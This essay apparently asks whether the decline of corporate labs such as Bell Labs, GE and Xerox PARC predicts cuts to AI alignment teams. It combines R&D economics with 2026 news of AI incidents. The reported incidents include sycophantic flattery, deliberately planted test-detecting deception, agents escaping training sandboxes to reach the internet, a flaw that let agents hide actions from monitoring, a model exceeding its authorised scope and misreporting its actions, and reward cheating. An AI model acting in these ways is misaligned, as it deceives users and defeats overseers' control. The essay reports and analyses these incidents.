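# Where the history of corporate research labs fails to predict the fate of AI alignment teams

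## Corporate research labs, alignment teams and the comparison between them

For much of the twentieth century, the largest American companies ran their own scientific laboratories. Bell Labs, owned by the telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor. DuPont's chemists produced nylon, and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the first personal computer with a graphical user interface. From the 1980s on, many of these companies turned their laboratories towards product work, and several shrank, sold or closed them.

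Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, now have research groups that outwardly resemble the old corporate labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others employ people to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Much of this work concerns systems further off than the next product, but the companies make money by selling models. Some people therefore expect these groups to decline as the old labs did. Whether they are right depends on what caused that decline and whether the same causes are present in AI companies.

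### What a corporate research laboratory was

A corporate research laboratory is a unit of a company that does scientific research apart from the divisions that make and sell its products. It usually does some basic research, which aims to understand something without a particular product in view. In 1885 T. D. Lockwood, head of the patent department at American Bell Telephone, declared that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". But General Electric (GE) opened a laboratory in 1900, after European chemists had developed rival lamps, and other large companies followed.

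Bell Labs is the usual example of a corporate research lab. At its peak in the late 1960s it employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of whom had PhDs. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) cites Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory for these figures. Fourteen Bell Labs alumni won a Nobel Prize and five won the Turing Award. But PhDs were only about 8 percent of the staff, so physicists who followed their curiosity were a small part of the organisation.

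Many of the laboratories that companies set up after the Second World War were funded by a corporate "tax" on the business divisions, and the head of research decided how to spend it, according to *Industrial R&D in transition* (Anderson and Butler, 2009). The study, done for the American Institute of Physics, drew on interviews with more than 130 people at 15 companies, most of them physicists. GE introduced its tax in 1946. One researcher who joined in the 1960s recalled that his first manager had spent 30 years at GE without visiting a business division.

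That degree of freedom was rarer than is commonly believed. Anderson and Butler found it at Bell Labs, GE, IBM and Kodak, and describe it as untypical of the other laboratories they visited. Arora and colleagues say that even in the most university-like labs, the science still aimed at some economic problem. Charles Steinmetz worked out his mathematics of alternating current at GE because engineers there needed to control it. So the decline was mostly in long-term research in areas where the company already had an interest. An alignment team is in much the same position, which makes the comparison closer than it would be if Bell Labs had pursued science without regard to the company's interests.

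### The decline in figures

The broadest figures come from National Science Foundation surveys. Research, both basic and applied, fell from about 30 percent of American business spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. The rest is development, the work of turning known results into products. The absolute amount of industrial research rose through the 1980s and then barely grew between 1990 and 2010, while total spending on research and development kept rising.

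Quartz misreports these percentages as the share of basic research alone. Within corporate research, the ratio of basic to applied work fell from 50.7 percent to 42.5 percent over the same thirty years. Combined with the overall shares, these ratios imply that basic research made up roughly a tenth of business R&D in 1985 and no more than about 6 percent in 2015.

The second set of figures covers individual firms. Arora and colleagues used Compustat, a database of company accounts, to identify all publicly traded companies headquartered in the US that did R&D between 1980 and 2015. They matched the companies' names to author addresses on articles in the Web of Science, an index of scientific journals, and to the owners of US patents. Among firms outside the life sciences with at least $10 million of R&D stock (roughly, accumulated past spending), the average firm published about 20 articles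 a year in the 1980s and about 10 in the 2000s. Its patents rose from about 10 a year to over 70.

Leaving out the life sciences affects the conclusions. Drug companies such as Pfizer, Lilly and Amgen published significantly more over the period, so corporate research declined in most of industry but grew in one large part of it. Anyone who predicts the fate of a new research group on the grounds that companies stop paying for science has to explain why drug companies did not stop.

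Two other things could make the fall in papers look worse than it was. First, the average drops when firms that never published much enter the sample, and Arora and colleagues attribute a significant part of the decline to this. But established publishers cut back too. Of the 902 firms that published at least one article in 2000, 671 published fewer in 2010. Some of that is selection, since a firm that happened to publish nothing in 2000 could not enter the count. Second, paper counts reflect what a company discloses as well as what its scientists do. In 1989 IBM adopted policies that rewarded researchers for patenting over publishing, and in the 1990s its articles fell by 9 percent while its patents doubled.

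At some companies, the decline in staff numbers is harder to explain away. GE's corporate laboratory employed 1,649 people with doctorates in 1979 and 475 in 1998, while the company's turnover grew from about $25 billion to $100 billion. IBM's count fell only from 1,300 to 1,200.

Arora and Belenzon (2023) later summarized this work in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*. They date the heyday of the corporate laboratory from the 1930s to the 1980s, and add in passing that it still flourishes in fields such as artificial intelligence. AI could be another exception, like drugs, or it could be at the stage Bell Labs had reached in the 1960s, and the aggregate figures are not enough to tell which.

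### What an alignment team does

Developers train a modern AI model on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the process is more like growing a system than designing one. Axios reports that by September 2026 every frontier company had a team to work out what the company's own AI was doing.

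An alignment team is a group inside an AI company whose main job is alignment research. One of its typical tasks is to build a model organism of misalignment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) includes this approach in its survey of the companies' safety papers. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study a disease in mice before treating people. Researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive. For example, it might behave well whenever the input looks like a test and badly otherwise. They then apply a proposed remedy, such as further training, and check whether the deception has gone or the model has only become better at passing the tests. Because they planted the fault, they know what to look for, which they would not know if the model had picked it up by accident. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises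 in ordinary training.

What comes out of such an experiment is knowledge about whether a remedy can be trusted. No customer buys that directly.

Other teams at the same companies also have "safety" in their names or job descriptions. Misuse teams try to stop people from using a model to commit fraud or break into computers, moderation teams enforce the rules on what users may generate, and policy staff deal with governments. If a model writes a fraudulent email on request, the problem is misuse, because the model did what the user asked. An alignment problem arises when the model doesn't do what the user intended, for example when an engineer asks it to fix a program and it reports success without having fixed it.

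Team names are a poor guide to which groups do alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the closure of a seven-person team that OpenAI had created to promote the company's mission, not to do alignment research. Although the closure seems to fit the history of corporate labs, it is at most weak evidence about alignment research groups.

A more serious difficulty is that alignment research overlaps with work on making models more capable. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of the field, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI capabilities that the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning. That seems too strong for work like the planted-deception experiment, which does not make any model more useful, but it is much more plausible for research on getting models to follow instructions.

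### The comparison and who makes it

The argument from lab history starts with AT&T and Xerox, which sold telephone service and copiers but also paid for groups of researchers whose results would come late, if at all. Arora and colleagues describe such groups as fragile because research projects have long horizons and few milestones that mean anything to a non-expert. Research therefore survives inside a company only if management shields it from the short-term demands of the business. But managers also worry that a laboratory isolated from the business may produce nothing the business can use.

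Alignment teams fit this description quite well. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind and OpenAI once gave alignment researchers a good deal of freedom and resources, and a former OpenAI researcher recalls being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. If alignment teams lose that protection for the same reasons corporate labs did, one would expect the same results: their work would shift towards product needs, the parent company would absorb or close them, their budgets would depend on the parent's finances and investors, they would publish less, and the parent would leave unused any research that doesn't serve its core business.

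Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument about alignment teams in print. People who invoke Bell Labs in connection with AI are mostly hopeful, and they are not discussing alignment teams. *The Next Bell Labs* compares whole frontier AI companies with Bell Labs and PARC and finds the same conditions for success emerging. Quartz describes Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the White House all invoking Bell Labs for new ventures that would use AI to do science. *Lessons from history’s greatest R&D labs* (2024) draws on the old laboratories to design a new AI lab, but warns that none of them is a perfect analogue.

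Pessimists tend to use other analogies, or none. On the forum LessWrong, the user ceselder predicted that AI companies would cut safety research first if venture money ran short, and compared it to cancer research at a tobacco company. The same discussion includes the reply that a tobacco company would very much want to make cigarettes harmless if it could. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes two of the outcomes on the list, AI companies tying research teams closely to product teams and keeping more of their findings internal, and blames commercial incentives. The closest scholarly comparison may be *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which mentions Bell Labs and corporate AI safety research in the same discussion. It mentions Bell Labs mainly to point out that even its Nobel Prizes usually involved universities.

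Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) is the closest link between the two histories. Yann LeCun, who had worked at Bell Labs, built it up as a place for long-term research. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that it had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured AI teams with commercial aims. FAIR's case shows that the pattern seen in older corporate labs can recur inside an AI company, but FAIR was not an alignment team, so its case does not show that the pattern extends to alignment research.

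The history also supplies fewer independent cases than the number of famous labs. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* notes that companies founded many of the central laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s in imitation of Bell Labs. These labs also faced the same economic pressures in the same decades. Their number is therefore weak evidence for a prediction about alignment teams, which has to rest mostly on the causes of what happened to the labs.

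### When a difference counts

Alignment teams differ from Bell Labs in many ways, but a difference invalidates a historical prediction only if it removes the cause of the historical outcome. Four differences look substantial enough to test: companies need some alignment work in order to sell their models, some of the companies began with a safety mission, time horizons in AI are short, and alignment results prevent harm, whereas the old laboratories produced inventions.

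The rule applies to each prediction separately, so a difference may defeat one and not affect the other four. If two causes were each enough to produce an outcome, removing one does not defeat the prediction. Defeating a prediction removes only one reason to expect the outcome, since something new may cause it. For example, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that some work on defending models against attack is safer to keep private, since attackers could learn from it. A company might therefore publish less for a reason that DuPont's chemists never had.

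One difference that fails the test is wealth. Frontier AI companies have been growing very fast, and it is natural to suppose that only struggling companies squeeze their researchers. GE was not struggling. It became steadily more profitable under Jack Welch, who took over in 1981, and the laboratory's funding did not fall. What changed was who controlled the money. The business units complained that the levy cut into their profits and that the laboratory did nothing for them. Walter Robb, who became head of the laboratory in 1986, worried that they would get it closed, so he had the corporation pay about 25 percent of the budget, for overhead only, and sent the researchers to the business units for all of their project money. Projects became smaller and shorter. A rich parent therefore does not defeat the prediction of drift, the gradual move of a research group from its own long-term questions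 to the near-term needs of products. (Nor is drift always permanent: by 2003 GE had started to move some of the money back towards longer-range work.)

Alignment teams also work closer to the product than much of PARC did, and this difference does matter. Xerox failed to profit from most of what PARC invented because the inventions were too far from what it sold, but it did very well out of the laser printer, which was close to its core business in copying. An alignment team studies what its company sells, so when its results make a model follow instructions better, the company has good reason to use them. A test for deception in systems that do not exist yet is still far from the product, as PARC's personal computer was. Closeness to the product also does not stop researchers' drift into product work, and may well speed it up, because there is always a next model to ship and the alignment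 researchers are the people who know how to fix it.

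## Why companies stopped paying for research

GE's business units complained that they paid for a laboratory and got little back. Economists had explained decades earlier why this would often happen to companies. They found it harder to explain why any company paid for science at all.

### Knowledge that a company cannot keep

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, set out the argument in 1959 in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A company can keep rivals out of its factory, but if its scientists work out why a material conducts electricity, it can't easily stop rivals from using the finding, especially once the scientists have published it. So when managers decide whether to pay for research, they count only the benefit their own company will receive.

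Suppose a discovery would cost $10 million and be worth $3 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $30 million, but none of them will spend $10 million to gain $3 million. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow published an argument similar to Nelson's, and economists have since followed them both in stating the point generally. According to the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003), an idea's value to any one buyer is usually less than its value to society, which is the sum of everyone's gains.

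Nelson gave other reasons to expect companies to do too little research. Basic research often produces results the scientists weren't looking for, so a company with many lines of business is more likely to have one that can use them. Those results may take a long time to earn money, and a company worried about surviving the next few years won't put much weight on revenue in fifteen. Close competition makes this worse, because a company in a crowded market has to patent a finding quickly or hide it, while a monopolist can hold on to it until it is ready for use. This is probably part of why the best-known laboratory belonged to AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service.

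Nearly half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of this but corrected two assumptions. He had thought nobody could patent the results of basic research, but American courts and patent officials proved him wrong by allowing patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. He had also half believed that basic researchers took little interest in practical uses, until he studied the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley's attempt to explain why led to new theory and a Nobel Prize. When research starts from a puzzle in a company's own technology, the answer is more likely to be useful to that company. An alignment researcher who asks why a model reported success on a task it had not done is in much the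 same position as Shockley.

### Why some companies paid anyway

American businesses spent over $22 billion on basic research in 2015, according to *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017), though on Nelson's argument alone they would do hardly any. The paper also cites Zvi Griliches, who studied roughly 1,000 large manufacturers from 1957 to 1977 and found that those that spent a larger share of their R&D on basic research were substantially more productive. Productive companies may have had more money to spend on science, but his result at least makes it hard to call the spending a mistake.

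*Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 1990) offers several explanations, according to a summary on AcaWiki. Established companies can plan far enough ahead to wait for a return, and some basic findings come about by accident during applied work. For example, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs found the radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to explain noise in an antenna. Companies may also need to do research to keep up with a scientific community, and where a government is the main buyer, research can serve as proof of competence.

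The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies can't use outside knowledge for free, because they need their own researchers to find, judge and adapt it. Scott Stern found in 2004 that scientists would accept about 20 percent less pay in return for autonomy, such as time to do and publish their own research. DuPont got nylon partly because it let Wallace Carothers, a young Harvard chemist, publish independent work.

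Arora and colleagues noticed that these explanations imply different responses when a rival builds on a company's research. A company that does research to win a reputation should want to do more, because the rival's use of it confirms the quality of the work. A company that does research mainly to develop its own products should cut back, because the rival has gained at its expense. Data on who uses corporate science can therefore help to distinguish between the explanations.

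### Internal use and spillover

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015. They found that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions (internal use) and less when rivals use it without paying (spillover). The model and detailed estimates are in the paper's 2020 working version, and the published numbers may differ a little.

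The model has two companies that sell competing products, and only company 0 does research. It first decides how much research to do, r. Then both companies decide how much to innovate, x₀ and x₁, and finally they compete for customers. Research makes innovation cheaper for company 0, and because results leak, it makes innovation cheaper for company 1 too. Company 0 chooses r to maximise its value

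v = Π(x₀, x₁) − φ(r; λ) × x₀ − γ × r

Here Π is company 0's profit from sales, φ is what each unit of innovation costs it, λ is its ability to use its own research, and γ is the price of a unit of research. At the best choice of r, a little more research neither raises nor lowers v:

(∂Π/∂x₁)(∂x₁/∂r) − x₀(∂φ/∂r) − γ = 0

The first term is the cost of spillover. It is normally negative because more research by company 0 leads company 1 to innovate more, which reduces company 0's profit. The second term is the gain from internal use, which is positive because research lowers φ. Company 0 therefore adds research until the saving on its own innovation just covers the price of the research plus the profit it loses to its rival.

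The better the rival is at learning from the research, the lower v is. But company 0 won't necessarily do less research. If its rival's new products push it to innovate more in response, research may become more worthwhile, and the theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Arora and colleagues used patents, which list the earlier work they draw on, including scientific papers. They counted citations to a company's papers from its own patents as internal use, and citations from other companies' patents as spillover, weighted by how much the two companies sold in the same markets. Companies with cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, or 3.1 after weighting. Much of the knowledge that leaked therefore went to companies that were not close competitors.

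In the main estimates, companies published about 0.33 more papers a year for each extra internal citation and about 0.21 fewer for each extra citation from a rival. Only internal citations to recent papers (no more than five years older than the patent) were associated with more research, which suggests that managers look at what scientists have done for the company lately. Fashionable fields attract both more research and more citations from everyone, which could hide the harm that rivals do. Arora and colleagues adjusted for this using differences in R&D tax credits, which lead rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to the science. The 0.21 figure includes this adjustment; without it, the estimated harm is about half as large. Similarly, the stock market valued a company's research more when the company used it and less when rivals did. Both findings are evidence against reputation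 as the main motive.

The research a company finds useful is largely the research that other companies use too. Company papers cited by the company's own patents received about 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers. On these estimates, a company also gained when its rivals published more. So each company is better off if the others publish and it doesn't.

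Over the whole period, citations from rivals, measured per patent and per available paper, rose by about 350 percent, and internal citations by about 150 percent. Arora and colleagues calculate that the net change could account for up to 40 percent of the fall in corporate publications. That looks like an upper bound, because they multiply elasticities, which describe the effects of small percentage changes, by these much larger rises. If the elasticities held constant over the full rise, the same figures would imply that publications fell by only about 13 percent, while papers per dollar of sales actually fell by about 60 percent. Spillover probably explains part of the decline but leaves much of it unexplained.

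The measure also has limits. Patents by companies in the sample cited only about 70,000 of the 800,000 papers, and companies can use research without citing it. Arora and colleagues checked the measure against a survey of laboratory directors, and companies whose patents cited science also tended to report using it. But the sample includes only publicly traded American manufacturers with at least one patent, and the researchers do not claim that their estimates are causal. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the 2017 version, which used different data and methods, one internal citation made up for four citations by others. In the 2020 version, it made up for fewer than two from rivals. The direction of the effect has been more consistent, and the comparison with alignment teams depends only on that.

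### Narrower companies and outside suppliers

Nelson's point about breadth suggests another cause. From the 1980s, many large American companies sold off divisions to concentrate on a core business. A narrower company is less likely to own a business that can use an unexpected research result, even if the result is just as good.

Companies also stopped paying for research because it became easier to buy inventions than to make them. The leading railways were already buying most of their technology in the 1870s, and the laboratory that the Pennsylvania Railroad opened at Altoona in 1876 tested supplies such as steel rails and lubricating oils. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, argue that antitrust pressure later helped push companies to do their own research by limiting other ways to grow. American manufacturers employed fewer than 3,000 scientists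 and engineers in 1921 and nearly 46,000 in 1946. When the government relaxed its merger policy in the 1980s, large companies could again grow by buying smaller ones.

By then companies could also buy more inventions from outside. Universities had at first helped corporate laboratories by training the scientists they hired. After the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own patents on government-funded research, they increasingly became an alternative source of inventions. Arora and colleagues report that American universities filed about 5,000 patents in 1995 and more than 20,000 in 2015, and that the number of new companies using university inventions rose from under 200 a year to more than 900. In their model, a large company stops doing its own research once start-ups supply enough ideas, even when society would be better off if it continued. The model leaves out the difficulty of managing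 researchers inside a business, and GE's history suggests that this omission is serious.

Their argument can't be the whole explanation either. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that start-ups with venture capital entered mainly the life sciences and computing. Hardly any entered chemicals and materials, yet large companies withdrew from research in those fields anyway. So companies sometimes gave up research that no outside supplier had taken over.

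### The funding condition

It is possible to put most of these causes into one inequality, the funding condition. It is a simplification for comparing the old laboratories with alignment teams, and none of the economists above proposed it. A company gains by paying for a research project if

d^T × p × (B − L) + M > K

- K is the cost of the project, which the company pays now.
- T is the number of years until the company can use the result.
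- d is the yearly discount factor, the value today of one dollar that will arrive in a year.
- p is the chance that the company uses the result.
- B is the benefit to the company, over and above what it could get by buying or copying someone else's result.
- L is the loss it suffers when rivals use the result.
- M is the value that the company's leaders put on the work apart from profit.

A company would refuse a project with K = 10, B = 40, L = 10, p = 0.5, d = 0.85, T = 10 and M = 0. If it uses the result, it gains 40 and loses 10 to its rivals, for a net gain of 30. The chance of that is 0.5, so the expected gain is 15. Discounting for the wait multiplies this by 0.85^10, or about 0.2, so the project is worth about 3 today, less than its cost of 10.

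In this example, the ten-year wait is enough on its own to make the project a bad investment, even though the benefit is four times the cost. If the company were certain to use the result (p = 1), the value would rise to about 6. If nothing leaked either (L = 0), it would rise to about 8, still less than the cost of 10. The project would be worth funding if the leaders cared enough about the work for its own sake, but M would have to be about 7, or 70 percent of the cost.

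These numbers are invented for illustration, and a discount factor of 0.85 is fairly demanding because it means the company wants a return of about 18 percent a year. The formula also multiplies both B and L by p, which wrongly implies that rivals can use the result only if the company does. In the most famous laboratory failure, rivals used results that the company did not.

### Xerox and the results it did not use

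Researchers at PARC developed the laser printer and the graphical interface, with the windows, icons and pointer that most computers now have. The printer made money because Xerox, as a copier maker, already had the factories, salespeople and customers for it. In the funding condition, p was high and B was large for the printer.

The graphical interface suited a business that Xerox was barely in. People from Apple saw it at PARC in 1979, and Apple sold it in its Lisa and Macintosh computers a few years later. Xerox tried to sell its own computer with the interface, but few customers bought it. Other inventions from PARC went to Microsoft and to 3Com, a maker of networking equipment.

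Arora and colleagues' measure doesn't clearly show that Apple did Xerox much damage, although they note that writers often blame these spillovers for PARC's eventual decline. Apple didn't sell copiers, so the measure would give a low weight to a patent citation from Apple to Xerox's research. The main problem was that Xerox itself had no good use for the invention (a low p and a low B), and Apple's success made the missed chance visible.

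They also point out that inventions such as the laser printer let Xerox recover its investment in PARC, at least for a time. A laboratory can therefore be worth its cost even if the parent company uses few of its results. But nobody knew at the start which projects would make money, so managers had to judge the portfolio as a whole, and their impression of it came largely from the failures. Arora and colleagues write in their 2018 paper that by the late 1980s, when a book about Xerox called *Fumbling the Future* came out, managers were more likely to associate corporate research with Xerox than with DuPont and nylon.

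### Why drug companies carried on

An explanation of the decline should also cover the companies that kept publishing. Arora and colleagues find the smallest decline in the life sciences, and the large drug companies published more than before, by the count in the first section. There are three plausible reasons for the difference.

Evidence is part of what a drug company sells. Regulators will not let it market a drug without trial results, and doctors want evidence before they prescribe. Pierre Azoulay, whose work *Back to Basics* reviews, found in 2002 that drug makers' publications influenced prescriptions for anti-ulcer drugs. Such research raises both p and B, and publishing it adds to the benefit.

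Patents also work unusually well for drugs. A patent on a molecule covers the product itself, and a rival can't easily make a slightly different version that does the same job, so L stays small even when the company publishes. Arora and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation.

The third reason is public money. The American government greatly increased its spending on biomedical research. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson argued in 1998 that drug companies needed their own basic research programmes to work with publicly funded scientists. On that view, more public spending on research raises the return on a company's own research.

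These studies don't separate the three reasons, and Azoulay's evidence covers only one class of drugs. The exception could help an alignment team a lot if demand for evidence is the main reason, but it helps little if patents are, because a rival can adopt a training method inside its own data centres without anyone outside noticing.

Outside suppliers need not end research inside large companies. Start-ups were especially active in the life sciences, yet large drug companies still did research, partly because someone had to judge and develop what the start-ups offered. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the COVID-19 mRNA vaccine drew on research at the University of Pennsylvania, technology from start-ups such as BioNTech, and Pfizer's testing, production and distribution. Arora and colleagues had argued in 2019 that small companies and university licensing offices cannot fully replace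 corporate research, because large laboratories could combine many disciplines at the scale hard technical problems required.

### The five predictions

The first prediction is that work drifts to product needs. A manager who applies the funding condition will choose projects with a small T and a large p. If the project in the example paid off after one year instead of ten, it would be worth nearly 13 against a cost of 10, and the manager would approve it. Work can drift even without a budget cut if the people who approve projects judge them by their return to the business, as GE's divisions did once they controlled the project money.

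The second prediction is that the company absorbs or closes the separate unit. A separate laboratory exists largely to protect projects that the divisions would refuse. Once short projects replace these, the divisions can run the work themselves and save the overhead. A company may also close a laboratory when it can buy similar results elsewhere, which lowers B. Xerox made PARC a separate company in 2002, and DuPont closed its central laboratory in 2016. This prediction is less certain than drift, because a company can keep a product-focused laboratory for decades.

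Third, the budget follows the parent's finances and investors, and here d and M matter most. A company that is short of cash, or whose owners want their money sooner, values future income less, which lowers d. If d falls from 0.85 to 0.80, the ten-year project loses about 45 percent of its value and a one-year project only about 6 percent. M depends on who is in charge, and new leaders or owners may not care about the work at all.

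The fourth prediction, that the laboratory publishes less, comes from L. A company that still wants the research can reduce its losses by keeping the results to itself. Each company also benefits from what others publish, so any of them can gain by being the first to withhold results. But if scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, as Stern found, secrecy makes them more expensive to hire, so a company will probably withhold only its most valuable results.

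The fifth reason is that parent companies leave research unused when it doesn't serve their core business, as Xerox did with the graphical interface. The research is already paid for by then, but turning a result into something useful takes more money, as well as people who would otherwise be working on the main products. If the result is far from the core business, managers may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

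The table gives the terms that each of the four differences between alignment teams and the old laboratories would change:

| Difference | Terms it would change | Predictions it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need some alignment work in order to sell their models | Higher p and B and a shorter T, for that work only | Absorption or closure; budget cuts; unused results |
| Some companies began with a safety mission | Higher M | Drift; absorption or closure; budget cuts |
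| Time horizons in AI are short | Shorter T | Drift; absorption or closure; budget cuts |
| Results prevent harm instead of producing inventions | Lower L, possibly lower B | Publishing less |

The two changes in the last row have opposite effects. A company may lose little when rivals copy research that prevents harm, but it also gains little from that research if the harm would have fallen mostly on other people. Commercial need could protect an alignment team's budget and still speed up the team's drift.

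## Alignment work that a company needs in order to sell its models

Xerox could sell copiers for years without most of what PARC invented, but a frontier AI company can't sell a model that ignores what its users ask. So p and B in the funding condition are higher for at least some of the research alignment teams do. How much this protects an alignment team depends on how much of its research the company needs, and how soon.

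### Training on human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. After this training alone, the model may respond to a user's question with more questions, because documents often contain lists of questions. It may then be of no use to the person who asked, even if it is able to produce the answer.

Researchers found the main remedy while working on a different problem, which was how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked better. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to score well with the reward model. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. In 2022 Long Ouyang and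 colleagues at OpenAI applied training on human feedback to the language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it launched later that year.

The method is now a routine part of making the product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a text predictor on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then gives the model prompts, rates the responses and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the response is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. These signals are hard to sort into alignment work and product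 work.

However, a company's need for a method protects the research only once somebody can see that need. In 2017, no product needed this research. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without a chatbot to sell, and the method did not matter commercially until about five years later.

### Releases and training runs that companies stopped

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

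In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user figures were good. It reversed the decision after two days of watching how people used the model at full scale. What users like can therefore work against alignment, at least at first. OpenAI then decided that behaviour problems such as deception would count as reasons to block a release. Until then it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

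The interruptions of 2026 concerned models that act on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in the human feedback method) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. The largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that market pressure would help decide how long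 such efforts last.

The second pause came a month later. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet.

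On 23 October, OpenAI described its new containment measures, including offline training environments, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research reported on a review they did earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

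These two pauses are weaker evidence of a need for alignment research than they look. OpenAI spent much of the time on security engineering that a company could do without an alignment team, such as isolating networks and hardening the software that contains its agents. But it also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the more secure systems.

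GPT-6.1 Astra is a much better case, because alignment failures evidently led OpenAI to hold back a launch at a bad time. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but shelved the plan after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 28 September, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model.

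If GPT-6.2 counts as the replacement, however, the alignment failure delayed OpenAI by only a matter of weeks. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), from the Azerbaijani site InfoCity, reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for the release.

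Anthropic also interrupted its work, for different reasons in different cases. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings with tasks for the model to solve) for several weeks after it found that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. Some were still paused when the post came out. The post also describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing most new features. That effort began in early April, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer. The reassignment was a large commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic made it for security, partly because well-resourced attackers might want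 to steal a model, so it is little evidence of demand for alignment research.

Two smaller interruptions at Anthropic are more relevant. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to an imagined reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding too many caveats. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, including tasks on which a model could get the reward by cheating. Both times, an alignment problem delayed work on a future product before any customer had seen it.

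### A release that went ahead with weaker monitorability

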